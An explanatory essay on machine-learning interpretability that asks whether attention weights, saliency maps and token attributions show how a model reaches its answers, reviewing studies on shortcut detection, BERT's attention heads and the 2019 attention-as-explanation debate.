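# Does Knowing Where a Model Looks Tell Us What It Is Doing?

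## What it means for a model to look at something

Machine-learning models turn an image or a text into an answer through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reasons for the answer directly from those steps. Researchers therefore often explain an answer by showing which image regions, words or earlier reasoning steps the model attended to, or which of them the answer was most sensitive to, usually with a heat map or highlighted words. People use these displays to look for errors and biases in a model and to decide how much to rely on it.

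In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that knowing "where the network is looking within the image" doesn't tell the user "what it is doing with that part of the image". She grants that a heat map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but says it omits how the classifier uses the rest. The same photograph can therefore produce nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

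"Looking" is a figure of speech that covers at least four kinds of evidence, which measure different things: attention weights, gradient saliency maps, token attributions, and explicit looks, such as a crop the model requests.

### Attention weights

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Attention is the step that moves information from one token's position to another's. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the formula that models still use:

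Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors stacked into the matrices Q, K and V. To gather information for one position, the model compares its query with the key of every available position, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products to get a score. It divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, because very large scores would slow down training. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

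Suppose a model is gathering information for "good" in the three-token sequence "not", "very", "good". In a model that writes text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "good" can draw on all three tokens. Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so dₖ is 4. The query and the other numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
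|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| very | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| good | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). Someone who saw only the weights would report that "good" attended mostly to "not". If training had given "not" the value (−1, 0) instead, the weights would be the same, because they don't depend on the values, but the first entry of the output would change sign, giving (−0.58, 0.33).

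An attention weight is therefore the factor by which the model multiplies one position's value at one point in the computation. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads in each of eighteen attention layers, so translating one sentence produces 144 tables of weights. A single attention map shows one of these tables or an average of several. In the later layers, the vector at the position of "not" already contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the word itself contributed much.

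### Gradients and attribution scores

A gradient saliency map leaves the attention weights aside and measures sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with an image classifier that had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs. The score S that such a network gives to a category is a very complicated function of the image I. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates it:

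S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient. Each of its entries is the rate at which the score changes when the corresponding entry of the image changes slightly. At each pixel, the saliency map plots the largest absolute value of these rates across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to outline objects and entered a 2013 competition in finding objects in photographs. Their network was trained only on category labels, not object positions, and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their entry the year before, which was trained on marked positions, had an error rate of 50.0%.

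The plain gradient is limited because it describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give x no importance, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

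Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The formula averages the output's sensitivity to feature i along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Since x changes by 2, its score is 1. The scores of all features always add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

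Completeness does not settle how to divide the total. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a model produces one output from many features, so infinitely many sets of scores add up correctly. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs and averages over every order in which the features could change, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method to meet certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers then found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness under four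 other sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Under the formula, a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even when its blackness identifies the object. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that a heat map means little unless its makers report them.

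Token attribution applies the same idea to text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines it as a list of scores, one for each input token, that estimate the token's importance to the prediction. What a score measures depends on how the researcher computes it, so two passages with similar highlighting can show different quantities. Some methods delete or mask a token and record the change in the output. Others use gradients or attention weights, fit a simple model that imitates the large one near a single input, or average a token's contribution over many combinations of tokens.

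### Explicit looks

Some models also look in a more literal sense. OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, since retired from ChatGPT, which could use software tools to crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asks what is written in a photographed notebook. The model enlarges the photograph, rotates it because the writing is upside down, crops the lower part and reports a note about finishing a roadmap by 4 February.

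Crops of this kind are logged, so anyone can check, without gradients or access to the network's internals, which part of the picture the model requested. The log shows that those pixels entered the model's input again. It doesn't measure how much they affected the answer, which might have been the same without the crop.

### Where and what

All of this is localization evidence, which shows which part of an input, or which earlier step, a model attended to or was sensitive to. A mechanism claim describes the operation the model performs on that information. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a causal mechanism as a function that transforms causes into effects in a lawlike way. Their example is a language model that receives "ABABA" and predicts "B". Certain attention heads search for an earlier "A", others attend to the token that followed it, and the model predicts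 that token again. This account specifies a search and a repetition, so we can use it to predict the model's output on untested strings. Some researchers require an account of the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, this one covers only one component, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

Pictures show most clearly how many interpretations a map leaves open. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a heat map for a photograph that a network correctly classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map is brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the network relied on the colour or the shape of these marks, and the network's maps for other birds nearly always highlight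 the head or upper body too. In another example from the paper, a network estimates the ages of people in three portraits as 3 to 7, 25 to 32 and over 60, and all three maps highlight the eyes. Further analysis of the network's internal features suggested that it had responded to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult and wrinkles in the oldest face.

The same gap exists for text. Sun discusses a fact-checking task in which a model compares a claim with a passage of evidence, and the word "Rodney" appears in both. Scores for individual tokens can mark "Rodney" as important, but they cannot show that the two occurrences support the verdict because they match. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Integrated Gradients, does not address "the logic employed by the network". Localization evidence can still rule out some claims about mechanism.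 If the age estimate really is insensitive to everything outside the eyes, the network does not rely on hair colour to make it.

That inference requires the map to reflect the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, reject the odd ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful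 explanation of it. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

A map can faithfully show where a model looks without showing how the model uses what is there. An unfaithful map can highlight what a person would have looked at and so lead readers to infer a mechanism that the model does not have.

### Interventions

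Reading a map is observation. In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an input or an internal value and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher intervenes by painting over the woodpecker's red stripe and recording the new score.

Ablation is an intervention that removes or blanks out part of the input or the model. Inside a network, this usually means overwriting a value with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the average slightly more principled.

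Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computed on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the researcher saves a value from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it at the same place during the run on "The Colosseum is in", to see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Patching gives finer control than ablation. An internal value in the Colosseum run may reflect the sentence's language, the fact that it describes a place, and the specific landmark, and zeroing the value disturbs all three. Heimersheim and Nanda instead patch in values from "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence, which differs only in the language. Copying a value from the normal run into an altered one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour,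 and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

Patching also starts by finding places in the model. It comes closer to supporting a claim about mechanism because the researcher chooses which property differs between the two inputs, and so learns something about what the value at that place represents.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about how much we can infer from where a model looks. One view is that where a model attends, or what its output is sensitive to, is real evidence of how it reached the answer. A second view denies that attention weights explain a model's predictions. This view is at the centre of a dispute that began in 2019, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys that dispute. A third view, Rudin's, is that even a correct map of where a model looks does not establish the mechanism behind its answer. A fourth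 is that where a model looks supports a claim about its reasoning only after an intervention has tested it.

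## The case that looking reveals reasoning

The view that looking reveals reasoning starts from an analogy with human gaze. People asked to name the game in a photograph look at the player and the racket, while people asked to name the playing surface look at the floor. Someone who knew only where they were looking would still have a good idea of what they were trying to work out.

Attention also limits what information a model can use, because in a transformer only attention carries information between tokens. If no attention head carried anything from the word "not" to the position where the model produces its answer, either directly or through other positions, the word could not affect the answer. Any account of the model's reasoning that relied on the word would then be wrong. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a real attention map can make such an account unlikely but can't exclude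 it. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention "naturally interpretable because an attention weight has a clear meaning".

This kind of evidence is most useful when the possible explanations involve different parts of the input. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse" and the heat map is bright only in one corner, the classifier probably did not rely on the animal. A map can't distinguish between explanations that involve the same part, as with the woodpecker's markings, but on the optimistic view it is still worth using because it narrows the possibilities.

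Most of the best-known evidence for this view dates from 2016 to 2020 and comes from models much smaller than current ones. The same kind of map may be less informative about a current vision-language model.

### Comparing models with people

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, used visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image, to test the analogy with gaze. They gave online workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. The workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen just enough of it for someone else to answer the question. About 800 workers produced maps of the sharpened regions for nearly 60,000 questions. In a pilot study, a second group of people answered 78.7% of questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the workers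 had mostly sharpened the parts needed to answer.

Das and colleagues showed the workers the answer because workers who didn't know it often stopped too early, for example after finding two of the three players they had to count. The maps are therefore a better record of where the evidence for an answer is than of how a person searches for it.

The researchers then compared the human maps with attention maps from two VQA models. They reduced every map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells by attention and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

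| Map compared with the human maps | All questions | Human maps not centred on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not given |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from single words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from the whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Gaze predictor that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |

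The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. They also did worse than a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely, even though that program never receives the question. The program did well because it favours the centre of the picture, where the subject of the question often is. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that favoured the centre, the program's correlation with the remaining maps fell below zero, while the best model's stayed weakly positive. So some of the models' agreement with people depended on the question.

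Optimists can point out that these models were trained only to give correct answers, so any agreement with people emerged without being trained for. The more accurate model also agreed with people slightly more, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Das and colleagues suggested that developers could use the human maps to train models as well as to evaluate them. However, a model's map can correlate poorly with human maps and still show correctly which regions the model used. Agreement with people measures plausibility, and a model may have based its answer on regions that no person would have sharpened.

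Gaze is also imperfect evidence about people. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2013 experiment by Drew, Vo and Wolfe in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too. Hults and colleagues regard fixation alone as "a poor proxy for noticing", though they note that the experimenters did not specify exactly which answers counted as noticing.

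In another experiment they review, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. So many may have missed it because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside. The two experiments suggest that gaze is better evidence of what a person did not use than of what they did. The argument about information reaching a model has the same asymmetry, because information must arrive to affect the answer but may arrive without affecting it.

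### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed

Heat maps have most clearly succeeded at exposing shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They scored almost equally at recognising horses, with 81.6% and 80.5% average precision, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either.

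The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a category's score backwards through the model, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. For one horse photograph, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright notice in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar notices on about 20% of the horse photographs in the collection. Nobody had spotted this in the almost ten years the collection had been in use.

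They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the notice from the horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after they pasted the notice onto it. Removing the notice from the horse photograph hardly changed the deep network's output, so it is unlikely that the edit had simply spoiled the picture.

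The notice can't explain how the classifier recognised the other 80% of horse photographs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted its heat maps into groups automatically. Some groups centred on a horse and rider, and others on hurdles. Sorting the deep network's maps also exposed a shortcut. The researchers' software had added borders to make photographs square. On aeroplane pictures these borders were usually plain blue, and the network used them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the borders strongly affected its output. People had already inspected this network's maps for all 20 categories and missed the problem.

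The same researchers also used maps to study the strategy of a network trained to play the Atari game Pinball. The heat maps did not highlight the flippers, which ruled out the usual way of playing. To find out how it scored, the researchers watched its games and saw it nudge the table so that the ball crossed a high-scoring switch again and again. Such results can depend on the type of map. In another game, Breakout, relevance maps showed networks attending more and more to the tunnels they dug through a wall of bricks, while gradient maps of the same networks didn't respond to the tunnels at all.

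The better-known wolf and husky experiment tested something different. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture had snow or a light background, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

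The researchers therefore already knew about the shortcut, and tested whether other people could detect it. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model near one input and shows the parts of the picture that count most toward the prediction. The number of students who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Every student saw the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the pictures twice.

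In medicine, lettering on X-rays played the same role as the snow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a model could succeed by recognising the source. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, they suspected this before they had any heat maps.

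DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 that others had gathered from publications and websites, and their negative ones from a collection of 112,120 from a single American hospital. The networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The drop suggested that they were using a shortcut but did not show what it was.

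Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources. To test whether the letters affected the network's output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. For comparison, they then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters had, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they prove that the letters can change the network's output, but not how often the letters determined it.

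The maps also highlighted the patients' shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57. A test on new hospitals would not have exposed this shortcut, because the Spanish data had the same difference in shoulder position.

### Attention heads that follow grammar

Evidence from text comes from BERT, a Google language model whose base version has 144 attention heads. BERT learned mostly by filling in missing words and was not taught grammar. Clark and colleagues tested whether its heads followed grammatical relations, using newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated. For each word and each head, they checked whether the other word that received the most attention was the grammatically related one. They compared the best head for each relation with a simple rule that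 always picks the word at a fixed distance.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor to thing possessed | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads track one grammatical relation closely, but none tracks grammar as a whole. A small classifier that combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with information about the words did better, finding the correct grammatical link for 77% of words. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found specialist heads but no general one, in BERT and a related model. They concluded more cautiously that attention weights may not reveal much of what these models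 have learned about syntax. One of the studies reviewed in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) suggests that combinations of heads handle the more complex relations.

Clark and colleagues also found large weights that mattered little. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to a marker that separates passages of text. The head for direct objects, for example, mostly attended to this marker when the current word was not a noun. Gradients showed that changing the amount of attention to the marker hardly affected BERT's output. The researchers inferred that a head attends to the marker when the head's function doesn't apply, since its weights must still add up to 1. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes the same effect in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones.

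A match between a head and a grammatical relation is only a correlation, because the model might not use the information the head gathers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, causal evidence from about the same time strengthened the case that attention maps reveal syntax. They list that evidence under BERT, but it came from a different kind of model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads from transformers that translate English into other languages. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 heads.

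They multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, which could close to 0 and so remove the head. They then continued training with a penalty for every gate likely to stay open:

L = translation loss + λ × Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

A larger λ closes more gates. In the English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. The heads that attended to neighbouring words or to grammatically related ones were removed last.

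The order in which heads were removed is evidence that the syntactic heads helped the model translate. This evidence is weaker than that from the edited photographs, because the rest of the encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so the surviving heads may have changed. Closing a gate also removes whatever else the head contributes. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that a large share of heads could be removed at test time without much loss, and that some layers needed only one. A head can therefore have an interpretable pattern and still be dispensable. The mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* offers a possible explanation. In some versions, a model with H heads and F hidden features to detect can lose about H − F heads with little harm, which leaves roughly one head per feature.

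### What the successes have in common

The successful studies tested claims specific enough to be proven wrong. In the X-ray study, the researchers suspected the data before they made any maps, and in the husky study, the researchers had created the shortcut themselves. Nobody had suspected the copyright notice, so that hypothesis came from the map. The edits were essential there, because the map would also have shown a bright corner if the classifier had been responding to the grass behind the notice.

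The features were also easy to see and did not overlap with others. When a map highlighted a few letters at the edge of an X-ray, there was little doubt about what the network could be using. But when the maps highlighted the lungs, DeGrave and colleagues could conclude only that the network might be using genuine signs of disease. Grammatical relations are not visible in this way, but linguists had already labelled them, so Clark and colleagues could compare the weights with those labels.

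Each claim was then tested further, some more strongly than others. Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both changed the suspected feature and watched the output change. Ribeiro and colleagues relied on natural variation among 60 photographs, and the pruning evidence for BERT's syntactic heads comes from another model. The optimistic view is right that maps can lead researchers to a cause they would otherwise have missed, such as the copyright notice. But maps have also missed shortcuts that researchers planted, so a map with nothing suspicious in it does not show that the model uses no shortcuts.

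## The case against attention weights as explanations

The researchers who found the copyright notice and the X-ray lettering tested their maps by editing pictures, but researchers who used attention weights to explain text models rarely ran a comparable test. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote that they knew of no formal study of whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. Their own study started a dispute, at first about small recurrent networks and later about transformers.

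### Two tests on recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace mostly studied an older design than the transformer. In this design, a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads a text in both directions and builds a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum. Each text has only one set of weights, so researchers don't have to choose among heads, as they do with BERT's 144.

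"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if the rankings put every pair of words in the same order, and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. A τ of 0.37 means they agree on a little over two-thirds of pairs. The table gives average values for some of their datasets, with a range where the classes differed.

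| Dataset and task | Recurrent network | Each word processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital discharge notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

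The problem seems to come from the recurrent network, where the hidden state at "waste" also contains information from the words around it. A weight on that position is therefore not a weight on the word alone. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with a layer that handles each word separately, attention and gradients agreed much better (second column).

They did not treat gradients as the true measure of a word's importance. Deleting words one at a time gave scores that also agreed only weakly with attention, but generally agreed much better with gradients. They acknowledged that many unimportant words could add noise to τ, although that noise should have weakened the agreement between deletion and gradients too.

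In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights but kept the hidden states fixed. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

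In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. When the weights were changed to highlight "was", the model gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Positive cases in the Diabetes data were an exception, because a few words almost settle the diagnosis there, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

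Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.

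In the models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it left the decision unchanged for more than 85% of texts in each dataset. This could be because the texts were repetitive. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance,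 but limited this conclusion to text classification.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation test convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations. Finding a second set of weights that leads to the same output does not show that the set the network used is false or meaningless. Jain and Wallace had themselves said that their search might be uncovering other plausible explanations.

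Their second objection was that the network computes attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters it learned together with all the others, so a researcher can't swap the weights as if they were a separate part. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce the replacements. Their search was also easy, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust while holding a single output number steady.

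Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own. They first tested whether the network needed attention at all by fixing all weights to be equal and comparing F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On the two news datasets, F1 barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

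They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied a lot on negative Diabetes cases, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less remarkable.

In the third test, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently, by minimising

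difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ gives more reward for attention that differs from the original. On all four remaining datasets, they obtained networks whose attention differed from the original by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69, with about the same F1. So networks can have different attention and nearly the same predictions, although in most cases changing the attention while keeping the predictions was harder than the text-by-text search had suggested. Other researchers later deliberately trained models to show misleading attention.

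The last test gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well that network could then classify.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
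| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network on all four datasets, and the alternative weights hurt it badly on two. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, since a word can help predict the label without the LSTM having used it.

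Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction, but do not refute work that uses attention to provide plausible accounts.

### Why swapping the weights changed so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why these networks tolerate such different weights. The final layer is linear and the attention weights αᵢ sum to 1, so the score before its conversion to a probability is

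W(Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of word i, and W and b are the final layer's parameters. Each term in brackets on the right is the score the network would output if all its attention were on that word. If these scores are nearly equal, their weighted average is nearly the same for any choice of attention weights.

Tutek and Šnajder found that on the AG News dataset, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. The recurrent network had already encoded its prediction in the hidden states of most words before attention was applied.

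They then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word, and the average fell to 0.615. The penalty also made the network's predictions depend more on attention. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered F1 (here out of 100) by 13.4 points without the penalty and by 43.3 with it. With the weights left unshuffled, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. Tutek and Šnajder did not consider this sufficient to make attention a reliable explanation. The result does show that the answer to the 2019 question depends on how a network was built and trained.

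How well attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention acts much like a gate that scales each input when a model reads a single text, but not when the task relates two texts. Translation models, for example, get much worse when their attention weights are made equal. Much of the 2019 evidence came from tasks in which the models had little need for attention.

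### Saliency as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020) observed in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of the disputed papers used attention weights to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed saliency methods, such as gradients and Integrated Gradients, for this purpose. These methods typically cover the whole path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step along it. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients.

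Convenience is a poor reason to use attention as an explanation, because the gradients used in saliency methods take only one line of code and one backward pass to compute. In "The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" (2020), Bastings and Filippova accept that attention could suit other users and goals, and that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile in itself.

Their argument replaces one kind of evidence about where a model looks with another. They conceded that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs, so that the output changes because the input is unnatural rather than because the deleted words mattered. They also conceded that a list of scores explains a prediction "only in a very narrow sense".

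### Weight and contribution

Apart from the mixing of information between words, there is a simpler reason why a large weight can mislead. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so the size of that vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, with these invented numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of the product |
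|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 |

The output is (0.09, 0.5). A map of the weights would show almost all of the head's attention on A, yet B contributes more than five times as much to it.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector transformed by the head's output matrix. They applied this measure to BERT, whose heads often attend to the marker that separates passages. The larger the weight on that marker, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The weight and the vector's length largely cancelled, which explains why Clark and colleagues could change the attention to the marker with hardly any effect on BERT's output.

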